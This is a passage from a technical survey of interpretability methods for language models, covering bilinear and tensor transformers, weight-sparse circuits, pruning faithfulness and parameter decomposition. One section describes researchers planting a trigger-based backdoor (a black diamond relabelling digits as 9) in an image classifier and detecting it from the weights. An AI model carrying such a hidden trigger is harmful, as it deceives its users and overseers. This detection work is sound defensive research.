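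Choosing an output direction is harder in language models. A direction for a token makes sense near the last layer, but earlier layers write information for later layers to use. Pearce and colleagues took the directions from sparse autoencoders, which they had to train on text. They studied a six-layer model with 33 million parameters, trained on simple children's stories.

Their main example, which they say they cherry-picked, is a circuit for negated sentiment. One output feature in the fourth layer is active on words like "not" and "never" and changes whether the model is more likely to predict positive or negative words next. Its matrix $Q$ has large entries between negation features and sentiment features, hardly any between a feature and itself, and two outlying eigenvalues, 0.62 and −0.66. This is nearly the pattern of the product $x_1 x_2$. A sentiment feature on its own activates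 both eigenvectors about equally, so their contributions cancel. Adding a negation feature strongly activates the eigenvector with the positive eigenvalue. An attribution graph for one sentence could show that both features mattered, while the matrix also shows that neither is enough alone.

The two eigenvectors approximate the feature only moderately well. The correlation between its true and approximated activations is 0.66, or 0.76 for large activations on inputs where the feature is active. Across three language models of up to 335 million parameters, the average correlation was about 0.65 with a single eigenvector, and most features had a correlation above 0.75 with two. But a correlation of 0.75 leaves about 44% of the variance unexplained, and inactive features generally had lower correlations.

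The result also depends on the autoencoder. Pearce and colleagues trained one autoencoder 16 times as long as another on the same layer, and the average correlation rose from 0.17 to 0.59, although the reconstruction error fell only from 0.17 to 0.15. The layer's weights were the same both times, so how simple a layer looks depends partly on which directions a researcher examines. Pearce and colleagues also point out that nothing guarantees an eigenvector will represent a single concept, especially since eigenvectors must be perpendicular.

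### Tensor transformers

Bilinear MLPs still leave the softmax in the attention layers. Bilinear attention replaces it with a product of two scores. With two QK matrices, $M_1$ and $M_2$, a head adds

$$h(x)_i = \sum_{j \le i} (x_i^\top M_1 x_j)(x_i^\top M_2 x_j)\, W_{OV}\, x_j.$$

The weight on position $j$ no longer depends on the scores of other positions, so a high score for one token can't push the weight on another toward zero. The output is a polynomial of degree 5, since $x_i$ appears twice in each term and $x_j$ three times. A transformer made entirely of such parts is a *tensor transformer*. Its weights form fixed arrays of numbers, called tensors, that multiply several copies of the input.

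The polynomial for a whole model can still be too long to read. Each bilinear layer doubles the degree, so two in a row give degree 4 and three give degree 8. *Weight-based Decomposition* (2024) notes that tracing eigenvectors back to the first layer multiplies their number by the width of the residual stream at each layer. With 512 dimensions and six layers, that is about $10^{16}$ eigenvectors.

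Some questions can be answered without writing out the polynomial. *When Are Two Networks the Same?* (Nissen Gonzalez, Albuquerque and colleagues, 2026) extended cosine similarity from vectors to whole tensor transformers, calculating it layer by layer. Comparing weights directly can be misleading because different weights can compute the same function. For example, swapping $W$ and $V$ in a bilinear layer changes both matrices but not the outputs. The resulting measure, *tensor similarity*, ignores such differences, and a score of 1 guarantees that the two models' outputs are the same on every input, up to a positive constant factor.

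To test tensor similarity, Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues trained an image classifier on photographed digits and then added a backdoor that made it label any image with a small black diamond as a 9. Comparing outputs on clean images didn't reveal the change, but tensor similarity detected it and showed that it affected the class "9". An advantage of working from weights is that the researcher doesn't need to guess the trigger. However, the method doesn't identify the trigger, and it needs an earlier version of the model for comparison. The measure equals the models' average agreement on random inputs from a Gaussian distribution, although calculating it doesn't require generating any. Real inputs are distributed differently, so a change that matters a lot in practice could have little effect on the score. The closest the researchers came to a language model was a transformer with two layers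 of bilinear attention.

Replacing the MLPs reduces performance only slightly. In six-layer models trained by Pearce and colleagues, the popular SwiGLU version of the gated layer reached the bilinear model's final loss with 6% less training data. With equal training time, the difference nearly vanished. Replacing attention has larger drawbacks. Riggs (2026), in *Tensor-Transformer Variants are Surprisingly Performant*, trained four models with about 500 million parameters each and found that the full tensor version needed about 4% more batches of data to reach the same loss. Extra matrices in its attention layers also added about 10% more parameters. The comparison assumed that all versions ran equally fast, although softmax attention ran faster in practice. Riggs estimates that the true difference is between 15% worse and 10% better. At the size of GPT-2 Small, the tensor versions did much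 worse, possibly because the training settings had been tuned for softmax attention. The models also normalized their queries and keys, which isn't a polynomial operation, so the tensor description leaves out a small part of each model.

A milder change keeps the softmax and limits what each head can move. In *Legible-by-Construction*, Oskin (2026) passes every value in an attention head through a function that keeps it between 0 and 1, so it can serve as a detector for one property. Across five designs, each with 125 million parameters, training with added pressure towards clear and selective values turned 44–62% of these values into selective detectors. Language quality stayed about the same, though Oskin trained each design only once. Researchers still need to see which text activates a detector before they can name it.

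### Transformers with few nonzero weights

Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI kept softmax attention and standard MLPs, and reduced the number of connections instead. Their *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* describes models trained on Python code, with up to 99.9% of their weights set to zero. After each training step, the procedure keeps only the largest entries in every weight matrix and zeroes the rest. Training starts with all the weights, and the number allowed to be nonzero falls over roughly the first half of the run. The procedure also zeroes about three quarters of the activations at each point inside the layers.

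Each neuron can then read from and write to only a few dimensions of the residual stream, called *channels* here, which makes it harder for the model to spread one concept over many channels. Gao argues in *the difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity* that this is a straightforward way to rule out interference weights, but that it comes at a "terrible cost" in training.

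To find circuits, Gao and colleagues wrote 20 simple tasks with two possible answers, such as whether to close a string with a single or a double quotation mark. For each task, an algorithm learns which nodes it can remove while keeping the error on that task below a target. The nodes are single neurons, attention channels, and points where a layer reads from or writes to a residual channel. To remove a node, the algorithm replaces its activation with the node's average over the training data. At equal task error, the sparse model's circuits were about 16 times smaller than those from a dense model (an ordinary one, with mostly nonzero weights) with comparable language-modelling loss. The circuit's nodes are necessary for the task, since removing only those nodes severely harmed performance.

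The circuit for closing strings has 12 nodes and 9 connections. One neuron in the first MLP layer detects an opening quotation mark, and another records whether it is single or double. A later attention head uses the first signal to find the mark and copies the second signal to the end of the string, where that signal determines the closing mark.

A circuit for closing nested lists let Gao and colleagues predict an error the model makes. The model has to decide whether to write one closing bracket or two. One attention head averages an "open bracket" signal over all earlier tokens, and a second head treats a high average as a sign of nesting. Suppose a nested list has two open brackets. Among 10 tokens they give an average of 0.2, but among 40 they give only 0.05, less than the 0.1 from a single bracket among 10. The model should therefore mistake long nested lists for flat ones. They tested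 the unpruned model and found this error. Adding unmatched brackets in a comment before a flat list made the model mistake it for a nested one.

In a summary of the work, Gao describes the circuits as "global rather than datapoint dependent". They are global in that each circuit covers all the prompts for a task, whereas an attribution graph covers one prompt. But the algorithm builds each circuit from that task's prompts, so the circuit supports claims about that distribution and doesn't describe the whole model. The two neurons and two attention channels at the centre of the string circuit have 41 connections to the rest of the model, and the circuit uses 9 of them. The other 32 may matter on other text. The six channels in the bracket circuit have 283 connections, and components left out of the simplified account have another 1,217. Gao and colleagues hope that researchers could find the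 string circuit without task data, but think this would be hard for the bracket circuit.

The sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation, in training and in use, as dense models with similar capabilities. Making a model sparser simplifies its circuits but worsens its predictions. Making it wider can improve both, but Gao and colleagues have not been able to keep the circuits readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. In more complex tasks, some nodes still had several unrelated roles.

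### When a small circuit is the wrong one

Pruning searches for a small set of nodes that gives the right answers, but that set may reach them differently than the full model does. Drori (2026), in *Weight-sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, repeated the experiment on three English tasks. On two tasks, sparse models again had smaller circuits than a dense model. On the third, predicting a question mark or a full stop, only some of the sparse models had smaller circuits, and the difference in size was smaller.

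Drori then gave the pruning algorithm a nonsense task. The model had to continue a sentence with "is" if it contained a male name and with "when" if it contained a female name. Pruning produced a circuit of about 30 nodes that was right more than 95% of the time. The sensible version, choosing "he" or "she", needed only about 10 nodes, but a researcher could still easily mistake a 30-node circuit for a real discovery.

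Circuits for the sensible tasks could also misrepresent how the model works. In the full model, one head attended strongly from the last word to the name. The pruned circuit had no query or key nodes, so the same head attended equally to every position. The circuit still worked because its remaining value nodes were active almost only on names. One node also distinguished questions from statements in the pruned circuit but not in the full model.

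The clearest failure involved sentences with two names, where the model had to choose "him" or "her" to match the first. In all the sentences used for pruning, one name was male and the other female, so a circuit could get them right either by matching the first name's gender or by choosing the opposite of the second's. The two rules disagree when both names have the same gender. The full model was right on 81% of such sentences, so it couldn't have relied only on the second rule. Drori ran the pruning 100 times from different random starting points, and 77 runs met the target. Many of the resulting circuits failed on almost every same-gender sentence.

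These results don't show that the circuits published by Gao and colleagues are wrong. Drori replaced removed activations with zero, because that usually gave smaller circuits, but later suspected that averages would have been more faithful. With averages, even the "he" or "she" task needed about 100 nodes. Drori attributes these results to the pruning and draws no conclusion about weight-sparse training itself. Normalization also gave the pruned circuits an unfair advantage by scaling up weak signals that other nodes would have drowned out in the full model. Keeping the full model's normalization denominators removed this advantage and led to much larger circuits, which generalized better in one model but worse in another.

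A researcher who works on parameter decomposition suggested in the comments that pruning can result in a set of removals whose errors happen to cancel. A circuit should therefore also keep working when only some of the nodes outside it are removed, whether those nodes are picked at random or picked to break the circuit.

### Explaining one weight at a time

Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim avoid choosing a task by asking when each individual weight matters. Their method works as follows:

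1. Delete the weight and find the places in a text where the model's predictions change most.
2. Have a language model write up to 100 short Python functions that try to identify these places, for example by checking whether the current word is "import" or "from".
3. Restore the weight only where a function applies, and measure how much of the damage disappears.
4. Restore it only where the function doesn't apply, and measure again.

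If $L_0$ is the normal loss, $L_\varnothing$ the loss without the weight, and $L_f$ the loss when it is present only where function $f$ applies, the *recovery* is

$$1 - \frac{L_f - L_0}{L_\varnothing - L_0}.$$

Suppose deleting a weight raises the loss by 0.001. If restoring it where $f$ applies leaves a rise of 0.0001, the recovery is 0.9. To pass, a function needs a recovery of at least 0.75, and restoring the weight everywhere else must recover at most 0.25. The function must also apply to no more than half the text, which rules out descriptions like "always".

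Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim then tested the best function for each weight on new text from the same source. To pass the strictest test, a function needed a reliably high average score over ten fresh samples.

| Model | Pass on the original text | Pass on new text | Pass the strictest test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse, Gao and colleagues | 37.3% | 35.3% | 15.0% |
| Sparse, Drori | 21.4% | 17.2% | 9.6% |
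| Dense, Drori | 13.2% | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Dense, Pythia-70m | 12.0% | 5.0% | 0.4% |

The percentages cover only nonzero MLP weights, and the abstract's range of 12 to 31% doesn't match the rates for the strictest test. Drori's two models have the same architecture and training text, so comparing them gives the most direct evidence that sparsity helps. In the sparse models, roughly a quarter of the weights whose removal has a large effect pass the strictest test.

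Most nonzero weights still fail. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim conclude that the great majority of parameters in the sparse models have an explanation, but this counts the zeros, which make up about 98–99% of the weights. A zero rules out a connection, but the model's behaviour comes from the nonzero weights. The pass rate varied by up to about 30 percentage points depending on which language model wrote the functions, though the ranking of the four models stayed the same. Some of the failures may have simple explanations that the functions can't express, since the functions mostly use one token and its neighbours.

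Even a successful function explains when a weight matters but not what it contributes. One neuron in the model from Gao and colleagues is active on numbers. Each of its nine incoming weights has its own description, and several of these are for numbers of different digit lengths. These descriptions are more specific than "detects numbers", but a researcher would still have to work out how the model uses the neuron.

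### Whether the findings carry over to ordinary models

The models in everyday use are neither bilinear nor weight-sparse, so explanations of models with these properties may not apply to them. *Tensor Methods for Language Models* (2026), a survey, notes that gated layers with a nonlinear function remain the default in deployed models, and that getting a bilinear layer therefore requires training from scratch.

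Pearce and colleagues had already tried converting an existing model, which takes less compute. The nonlinear function in many gated layers is $z \cdot \text{sigmoid}(\beta z)$, which becomes the linear function $z/2$ when $\beta = 0$. They gradually lowered $\beta$ to zero in TinyLlama, a model with 1.1 billion parameters, over 120 million tokens of training, and then trained it on 280 million more. Its loss ended about 0.05 higher than that of a copy trained on the same data without the change. These 400 million tokens are a small fraction of the 3 trillion used in TinyLlama's original training. However, they measured only the loss, so the converted model might compute its answers differently from the original. Tensor similarity can't test this because the original isn't a polynomial.

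Gao and colleagues connect sparse models to dense ones with *bridges*. At each attention and MLP layer, one map translates the dense model's activations into the sparse model's, and another translates them back. Training also runs mixed models, which start with one model's layers and finish with the other's, and pushes their predictions towards the dense model's. A researcher can then change a channel in the sparse model and translate the change into the dense model. Making the "quote type" channel look as it would for a single-quoted string greatly increased the dense model's probability of closing a double-quoted string with a single quotation mark. A second test, on whether a line of code should end in a colon, had a weaker effect. Both tests show that the bridge found a direction that influences the dense model's answer, but not that the dense model computes the answer with the same circuit.

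Another possibility is that sparse and dense models learn many of the same mechanisms. Gao and colleagues hope to train sparse models as capable as GPT-3, whose circuits could show researchers what to look for in larger dense models. Dense models of similar ability also failed on long nested lists, but this is weak evidence of a shared circuit, because other circuits that average over earlier tokens could make the same mistake.

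Riggs suggests using tensor transformers themselves for narrow jobs where reliability matters more than general ability, such as driving. They wouldn't need to resemble other models then, but researchers would need to be able to explain a whole tensor transformer, which Riggs considers likely but debatable. For the largest models, Gao and colleagues propose training a bridged sparse model only on text about one important behaviour, such as deception or refusal. This would take much less computation than covering all the training data, but the choice of text would again limit what the explanation covers.

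## Parameter decomposition: splitting the weights into parts used on few inputs

Unlike bilinear and weight-sparse training, *parameter decomposition* starts from an ordinary trained model and looks for parts in its weights. It assumes that the model uses only some of its weights on each input. The weights that help close brackets in code, for example, probably do little for a sentence about a princess. If the assumption holds, a researcher could write the weights as a sum of parts and state which parts the model used on each input.

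Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, look for parts with four properties:

- The parts add up to the original weights.
- The model needs only a few of them on any one input.
- Removing any combination of the others, fully or partly, leaves the output on that input unchanged.
- Each part is simple.

The words "any combination" matter because the errors from several removals can cancel, as they may in pruned circuits. If one part adds 3 to a logit and another subtracts 3, removing both leaves the logit unchanged, but removing only one shifts it by 3, so both parts count as necessary under this rule.

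### From APD to VPD

Attribution-based parameter decomposition (APD), the earliest of three related methods, treated all of a network's weights as one long vector and split it into a sum of vectors of the same length, so each part takes as much memory as the whole network. Stochastic parameter decomposition (SPD) reduced the memory required by splitting each weight matrix into rank-one pieces. It also trained a second network to predict which pieces are needed for a given input, and checked the predictions by removing the other pieces at random.

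Researchers tested APD and SPD mostly on toy models with known mechanisms. Others applied SPD to a small transformer trained on an induction task and to a single layer of GPT-2 Small. On language models, removing pieces at random was too weak a check because it rarely selects the most damaging combination. When Bushnaq and colleagues trained a decomposition with random removals only, an optimizer could find combinations of supposedly unneeded pieces whose removal made the output worse than random guessing. Their new method, adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD), searches for such combinations during training.

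### How VPD works

VPD writes each weight matrix as

$$W = \sum_{c=1}^{C} u_c v_c^\top + \Delta.$$

Each term $u_c v_c^\top$ is a *parameter subcomponent*. It takes the inner product of its input with $v_c$ and adds that multiple of $u_c$ to the output. The remainder $\Delta$ is the difference between the weight matrix and the sum of its subcomponents, and training pushes it towards zero. Unlike a singular value decomposition, the sum can have more terms than the matrix has rows or columns, and the vectors don't have to be perpendicular, so the sum can represent mechanisms in superposition.

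A separate network then gives every subcomponent a *causal importance* $g_c$ between 0 and 1 at every token position. A value of 0 means removing the subcomponent there should not affect the output, and a value of 1 means the subcomponent is necessary there. The network computes these values from the model's activations at all layers and positions, including later positions. In the experiment described below, the network has eight layers, and its dimensions imply about 540 million parameters, eight times as many as the model under study.

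To test the importances, VPD multiplies each subcomponent by a mask

$$m_c = g_c + (1 - g_c)\, r_c, \qquad 0 \le r_c \le 1,$$

and runs the model with the masked weights. If $g_c = 1$, the mask is always 1. If $g_c = 0$, it can be anything from 0 to 1, and if $g_c = 0.4$, anything from 0.4 to 1. The output should match the original for every choice of the numbers $r_c$. Nobody can try them all, so training uses two kinds of mask. For random masks, VPD draws each $r_c$ uniformly. For adversarial masks, a second optimizer adjusts the $r_c$ to make the output as different from the original as possible. It also masks the remainder $\Delta$, which always has an importance of 0.

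Training minimizes a weighted sum of five losses:

| Loss | What it penalizes | Property it encourages |
|---|---|---|
| Random reconstruction | KL divergence from the original output under random masks | unneeded parts are removable |
| Adversarial reconstruction | the same divergence under adversarial masks | unneeded parts are removable in the worst combinations too |
| Importance | the sum of $g_c^{\,p}$ over all subcomponents | few parts per input |
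| Frequency | subcomponents that many positions need | simple parts |
| Remainder | the squared entries of $\Delta$ | parts add up to the weights |

The exponent $p$ falls from 2 to 0.4 during training, which brings the importance loss closer to a count of the subcomponents in use.

A rank-one subcomponent can still combine two unrelated mechanisms, and the frequency loss discourages this. Suppose one subcomponent is needed at eight positions in a batch, four times for one mechanism and four times for another. Splitting it in two doesn't change the importance loss, which is 8 either way. The frequency loss multiplies each subcomponent's count $n$ by $\log_2(1+n)$. The combined subcomponent contributes $8 \log_2 9 \approx 25.4$ and the two separate ones contribute $2 \cdot 4 \log_2 5 \approx 18.6$ in total, so training favours the split. Bushnaq and colleagues arrived at this formula largely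 by trial and error and don't claim it is the best measure of simplicity.

VPD needs text to decompose the model's weights. The weights are fixed, but the text determines how VPD splits them into parts. The published settings imply that the decomposition used about 13 billion tokens, a quarter of the number used to train the model.

### A decomposed language model

Bushnaq and colleagues applied VPD to a four-layer transformer with 67 million parameters they had trained on the Pile, a large public collection of text. They decomposed all 24 attention and MLP matrices but not the embedding and unembedding. Of the 38,912 subcomponents, 9,972 were still alive at the end, meaning their average causal importance was above one in a million. On average, a token position used 205 of these live subcomponents, about 2%.

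To see how much of the model the subcomponents capture, they ran it with different selections of them, always without the remainder. The last column shows how far into its own training the original model reached the same loss.

| Weights in use | Loss on new text | Equivalent share of training |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All subcomponents | 2.72 | 82% |
| Random masks | 2.84 | 27% |
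| Only subcomponents with importance above 0 | 2.94 | 12% |
| Only subcomponents with importance above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8% |

Most of a model's improvement comes early in training, so a small rise in loss, from 2.71 to 2.94, can correspond to a large share of training. With only the subcomponents that VPD marks as needed, the model predicts text about as well as it did 12% of the way through training. An account of those 205 subcomponents therefore misses much of what the rest of training added.

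In one comparison, which replaced all four MLP layers at once, VPD raised the loss less than per-layer or cross-layer transcoders did for the same number of active units. This held for three ways of counting the units. But VPD is trained on the model's final output, while transcoders are normally trained on the output of each layer. When Bushnaq and colleagues trained transcoders on the final output too, VPD's advantage disappeared. The best of these transcoders could beat VPD under the conditions they were trained for. In one such case, per-layer transcoders raised the loss by about 0.23, compared with 0.42 for VPD.

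Outside those conditions, the retrained transcoders failed badly. When transcoders trained on the original model's activations instead received activations containing earlier transcoders' errors, the loss rose by between 2.9 and 3.5. Transcoders trained with those errors failed when given the original activations, which suggests that they had learned to compensate for one another's mistakes instead of imitating the MLPs. VPD's loss rose by between 0.32 and 0.42 in every setting.

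The subcomponents were also about as easy to interpret as ordinary transcoder features, at least when importances below 0.1 were ignored. The researchers measured interpretability with an *intruder test*, in which a language model is given several texts that activate a unit, along with one other text, and has to pick out the one that doesn't activate it.

The decomposition is less stable when training starts from a different random seed. Bushnaq and colleagues matched each subcomponent to the most similar one in another run. The average cosine similarity was about 0.5 for the vectors $u_c$ and $v_c$ taken separately, and 0.28 for whole subcomponents. Decoder vectors of ordinary per-layer transcoders reached 0.81 in a similar comparison. There may be many equally good ways to divide the same weights, and the researchers doubt that a single correct decomposition exists. To support a claim that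 a particular subcomponent is *the* mechanism for something, researchers would need to find it again with a different seed.

### Why the parts for different inputs can be merged

A merged attribution graph is not guaranteed to describe the model on any of the original prompts. Bushnaq and colleagues argue that parts that can be removed in any combination provide such a guarantee. They begin with a decomposition that lacks it.

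The counterexample is a lookup table with a separate part for every training input. Each part alone gives the right output on its input. One more part, never marked as needed, makes the parts sum to the original weights.

The table splits a network with a single weight, $y = 2x$, into four parts, given three training inputs. Three parts have weight 2, each marked as needed on one input, and the fourth has weight −4. The parts add up to 2, the network needs only one per input, and each part is as simple as possible. On every training input, the one needed part gives exactly the right output. But the division into three comes from the number of training inputs and has nothing to do with the network, so a million inputs would produce a million parts.

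The table fails as soon as another part stays switched on. On the first input, keeping the second part gives a weight of 4 and doubles the output, even though that part supposedly doesn't matter there. Random masks would reveal this quickly because they often leave some of the unneeded parts switched on.

Now suppose a decomposition passes the test. Let $S_1$ be the set of parts needed on input $x_1$, and $S_2$ the set needed on $x_2$. Any set that contains $S_1$ gives the right output on $x_1$, and any set that contains $S_2$ gives the right output on $x_2$. The union contains both, so

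$$f(x_1 \mid S_1 \cup S_2) \approx f(x_1) \quad\text{and}\quad f(x_2 \mid S_1 \cup S_2) \approx f(x_2),$$

where $f(x)$ is the original output and $f(x \mid S)$ is the output with only the parts in $S$. A researcher could add a third input in the same way, then a whole task, and continue towards an account of the full model.

The same requirement should stop VPD from dividing one general mechanism into many narrow ones, as transcoders often do when given more features. To test this, Bushnaq and colleagues gave VPD between half and four times the usual number of subcomponents. By this test's count, VPD used between 6,500 and 7,000 each time, while transcoders used roughly as many features as they were given.

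The guarantee is only that the merged parts still produce the right answer on both inputs. A researcher still has to work out how they do it. The guarantee also becomes less informative as the union grows, because the union over all inputs is the whole model, which trivially gives the right answers. The approach is useful for a task such as closing brackets only if all the examples together need far fewer than the 9,972 living subcomponents.

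### How well the guarantee holds

The argument assumes that the output really does survive every combination of removals. To test this, Bushnaq and colleagues let an adversary search for the worst masks and gave it more and more optimization steps:

| Adversarial steps | KL divergence from the original output |
|---|---|
| 20 | 0.83 |
| 40 | 1.35 |
| 80 | 3.84 |
| 160 | 25.3 |
| 320 | 40.2 |

For comparison, a model that gave every token in its vocabulary the same probability would have a divergence of at most 10.8. So after 160 steps, the adversary can make the model's predictions far worse than uniform guessing, using only subcomponents that VPD marked as unneeded or partly needed.

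Bushnaq and colleagues reply that complete robustness would be the wrong goal. Suppose 100 circuits are inactive on some input, but because of superposition each still shifts a logit by 0.1, half of them up and half down, so the shifts cancel. An adversary that removes the 50 downward ones raises the logit by 5, even though it would be reasonable to say that the model wasn't using any of these circuits. A decomposition robust to this attack would need to mark all 100 as important, and the description would no longer be short.

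To keep the adversary from exploiting such noise, the test applies the same removals to a whole batch of 128 texts. The figures in the table include this restriction. Noise specific to single texts is unlikely to explain the whole collapse, since one set of removals ruined the predictions across the batch. The researchers think much greater robustness is possible, but say it is unclear whether the current decomposition is robust enough for merging.

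They propose a practical standard instead: a decomposition has to hold only for removals that someone would realistically make. For example, after the subcomponents needed for biology are deleted, the model should behave as before on other subjects. Merging the parts used on two inputs is a much milder test than letting an adversary choose the mask. Random masks raised the loss only from 2.71 to 2.84, so the union of two inputs' parts probably works on most pairs. Running the model on many such unions and measuring the divergence would test the claim more directly than either random or adversarial masks.

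### One attention behaviour across several heads

Subcomponents of the query and key matrices extend across all the heads in a layer, so VPD can describe attention that several heads carry out together. With $u_c^h$ for the part of $u_c$ that belongs to head $h$, the head's attention score from position $i$ to position $j$ is, apart from a constant factor and the small remainders,

$$s^h_{ij} = \sum_{c,\,c'} (v_c \cdot x_i)\;\big[(u_c^h)^\top R_{i-j}\, u_{c'}^h\big]\;(v_{c'} \cdot x_j).$$

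Here $c$ indexes query subcomponents, $c'$ indexes key subcomponents, and $R_{i-j}$ is a fixed rotation that this model uses to represent the distance between two tokens. Each term is the *data-dependent interaction strength* of one pair of subcomponents. The terms add up to the score, as QK attributions do for pairs of features.

The bracket depends only on weights and distance. Scaling it by the lengths of $v_c$ and $v_{c'}$ gives the *static interaction strength*, which shows the distances at which a pair of subcomponents could raise or lower attention. Determining its sign requires data, because whether a positive bracket raises the score depends on the signs of the two activations. Bushnaq and colleagues use the average sign of each subcomponent's activation on tokens where that subcomponent is important.

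They used both measures to study attention to the previous token. Head 1 in the second layer puts about 60% of its attention on that token and looks like a standard previous-token head, but other heads in the layer also attend to recent tokens. In several heads, query subcomponent 316 and key subcomponent 329 have a strong static interaction at short distances and a weak or negative one further away. These subcomponents are important on 96.7% and 99.8% of tokens, respectively.

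Removing query subcomponent 316 sharply reduced attention to recent tokens in every head that had attended strongly to them. Removing any other query subcomponent in the layer barely changed this attention. Someone studying single heads would have attributed this behavior mostly to head 1, even though the layer produces it as a whole.

The static strength of a less active query-key pair can't show when the pair matters. Query subcomponent 308 has a large activation on verbs like "is" and "seems", but it is usually important only if "it", "there" or "here" came earlier, because it can affect the model only by raising an attention score, which requires a matching key. Paired with a key subcomponent for the word "it", it often connects a verb to an unrelated "it" in an earlier sentence. Describing the pair as "detects *it is*" would hide this mistake.

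### Why the graphs do not yet explain the computation

To follow a prediction through all four layers, Bushnaq and colleagues build attribution graphs whose nodes are subcomponents. An edge from $c'$ to $c$ has the weight

$$\frac{\partial a_c}{\partial a_{c'}}\; a_{c'}\; g_{c'},$$

where $a_c$ is the activation of subcomponent $c$, and the derivative counts only direct effects. Before drawing the edges, they remove subcomponents that aren't needed for the prediction in question.

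In "The princess lost her crown", the model gives "her" a probability of 0.586 after "lost". One method of pruning the graph required the prediction to hold under random and adversarial masks. The other only required the remaining subcomponents to produce "her" by themselves.

| Method of pruning | Subcomponents | Probability of "her" using these alone | With random masks | With adversarial masks |
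|---|---|---|---|---|
| With random and adversarial masks | 150 | 1.000 | 0.999 | 0.443 |
| Without either | 6 | 0.895 | 0.969 | below 0.0005 |

The six-part graph is easy to read. Four subcomponents carry the information that a princess is female to the next position, and the other two detect the verb "lost" and promote a pronoun. The same six also predict "her" for "The lady lost her crown". But they give "her" a much higher probability than the full model does, because they leave out the subcomponents that favour other words. The pruned circuits that Drori found in weight-sparse models could mislead in the same way.

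Such a graph can fail to show that some of its subcomponents matter, as happens with a second prompt, "< u , v >". The second layer's attention uses certain subcomponents to write its output at "v", and removing them from the model lowers its probability of the closing bracket from 0.547 to 0.015. When only the graph is running, removing the same subcomponents leaves the probability near 1, and tests of the graph reveal their importance only when adversarial masks are used.

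Bushnaq and colleagues acknowledge that even the graph with 150 subcomponents doesn't explain the computation. An edge records how strongly one subcomponent influenced another on this prompt, but not the function that connects them. Suppose $a_{c'} = 2$ and $g_{c'} = 1$. If $a_c = 4a_{c'}$, the edge has a weight of 8. If $a_c = a_{c'}^2$, the derivative at 2 is also 4, so the edge has the same weight. When $a_{c'}$ rises to 3, the first function gives 12 and the second gives 9, so the graph alone isn't enough to calculate the model's output on a new prompt.

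In MLP layers, the missing functions can be complicated. VPD splits the matrices before and after the neurons but leaves the neurons intact, so a subcomponent after them may depend on a nonlinear combination of all the subcomponents before them. Transcoders avoid this by replacing the neurons, and bilinear layers avoid it by using products. A preliminary check found that many of the strongest interactions were within groups of related subcomponents or involved a few subcomponents that interact with almost all the others. Bushnaq and colleagues find this encouraging but call their measure crude, and they didn't test how the interactions affect the output.

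Editing the weights is another way to test whether a subcomponent's function matches its label. The researchers chose a subcomponent that is active on the first character of emoticons such as ":)" and changed its output vector so that the model would continue with "o", as in ":o". The edit worked, with some side effects elsewhere. A standard fine-tuning method did better than this manual edit when it had 947 examples, but with only ten it disturbed unrelated text more. The researchers acknowledge that they picked a favourable case.

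### Cheaper decompositions of larger models

Two later methods decompose matrices in much larger models, partly by giving up what makes VPD expensive. *Activation-supported parameter decomposition* (ASPD), from Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026), in *Weights Read and Write Features*, replaces the causal importance network with a sparse autoencoder on the residual stream. Each autoencoder feature switches one rank-one weight component on or off:

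$$\hat{y} = \sum_c \mathbf{1}(a_c > 0)\,(v_c \cdot x)\, u_c.$$

ASPD jointly trains the features to reconstruct the residual stream and the weight components to reproduce the output of the one matrix being studied. Unlike VPD's, its training signal doesn't have to pass through all the later layers.

*Sparse weight decomposition* (SWD) approximates a matrix by the product of two matrices that are mostly zeros, $W \approx AB$ (Yan, Huang and colleagues, 2026, *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction*). Each column of $A$ and the matching row of $B$ form a unit that reads from a few input coordinates and writes to a few output coordinates. SWD has no switches, so the units are the same on every input. Sparsity applies to the units' connections rather than to how many units are active.

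| | VPD | ASPD | SWD |
|---|---|---|---|
| What selects the parts for an input | a separate importance network | autoencoder features | nothing, all parts stay on |
| What training tries to match | the model's final output | the output of one matrix | the output of one matrix, or the matrix itself |
| Unneeded parts removable in any combination | trained for | not required | not required |
| Largest model | 67 million parameters | Qwen-3-8B, 8 billion | Qwen3.5-27B, 27 billion |
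| Matrices decomposed in that model | 24 | 1 in the main comparison | 1 |

Cao and colleagues compared ASPD with VPD on one matrix each from GPT-2 Small, Gemma-2-2B and Qwen-3-8B, with an average of 32 components active per token. On Gemma, ASPD scored 0.62 in the intruder test and VPD scored 0.20, which is chance level. VPD's components were also highly redundant, with an average overlap of 0.44 between the tokens that activate two components, compared with 0.03 for ASPD. VPD had done much better on the small model it was developed on, so the result could reflect either a limit of the method or unsuitable settings for a larger model. Adding ASPD's local training signal to VPD helped, but VPD still did worse than ASPD.

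ASPD omits VPD's losses for removing parts and for making the parts add up to the weights, because Cao and colleagues found that these losses had mixed or negative effects. ASPD's components may be easier to label, but the argument for merging the parts used on different inputs doesn't apply to them. ASPD instead connects components in different matrices by multiplying how strongly they are active together by how well one's output vector matches the other's input vector. For indirect object identification, this recovered components in several heads with roles that earlier researchers had described.

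Yan and colleagues tested SWD by extracting circuits for four tasks, including indirect object identification and comparing years. They ranked the units on one set of prompts, then measured the model's performance on new prompts with only the top units and with those units removed. To keep the comparison fair, they compared circuits only between replacements whose loss before pruning differed by at most 0.001. They report that SWD needed less than 1% of the data that transcoders and VPD used, and typically reached the same scores with fewer connections. The original form of VPD couldn't match the required loss, so for the circuit comparison they used a modified version that reconstructs the matrix's output.

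A circuit with few connections can still be hard to read, because SWD's units read from and write to the neurons and channels of an ordinary dense model, which are often hard to interpret. Yan and colleagues also replaced all 48 attention and MLP matrices of GPT-2 Small together, but the errors added up, so they had to fine-tune the nonzero values on next-token prediction. The fine-tuned factors are no longer just a rewriting of the original weights, and could reach the same predictions by a different computation.

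SWD can also run without any text, by minimizing $\lVert W - AB \rVert^2$ over the weights alone. Yan and colleagues use activations by default because the text-free version treats every input direction as equally important. It can use many of its limited number of nonzero entries to fit directions that rarely occur in the model's inputs, leaving larger errors on directions that occur constantly.

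## Whether weights alone can say what a circuit does

The text-free version of sparse weight decomposition needs only the weights, but almost every other method uses text somewhere. The hope of doing without text rests on a short argument:

1. The weights fix the model's output on every input.
2. A mechanism is a fact about how the model produces its outputs.
3. So researchers can read mechanisms from the weights, without data.

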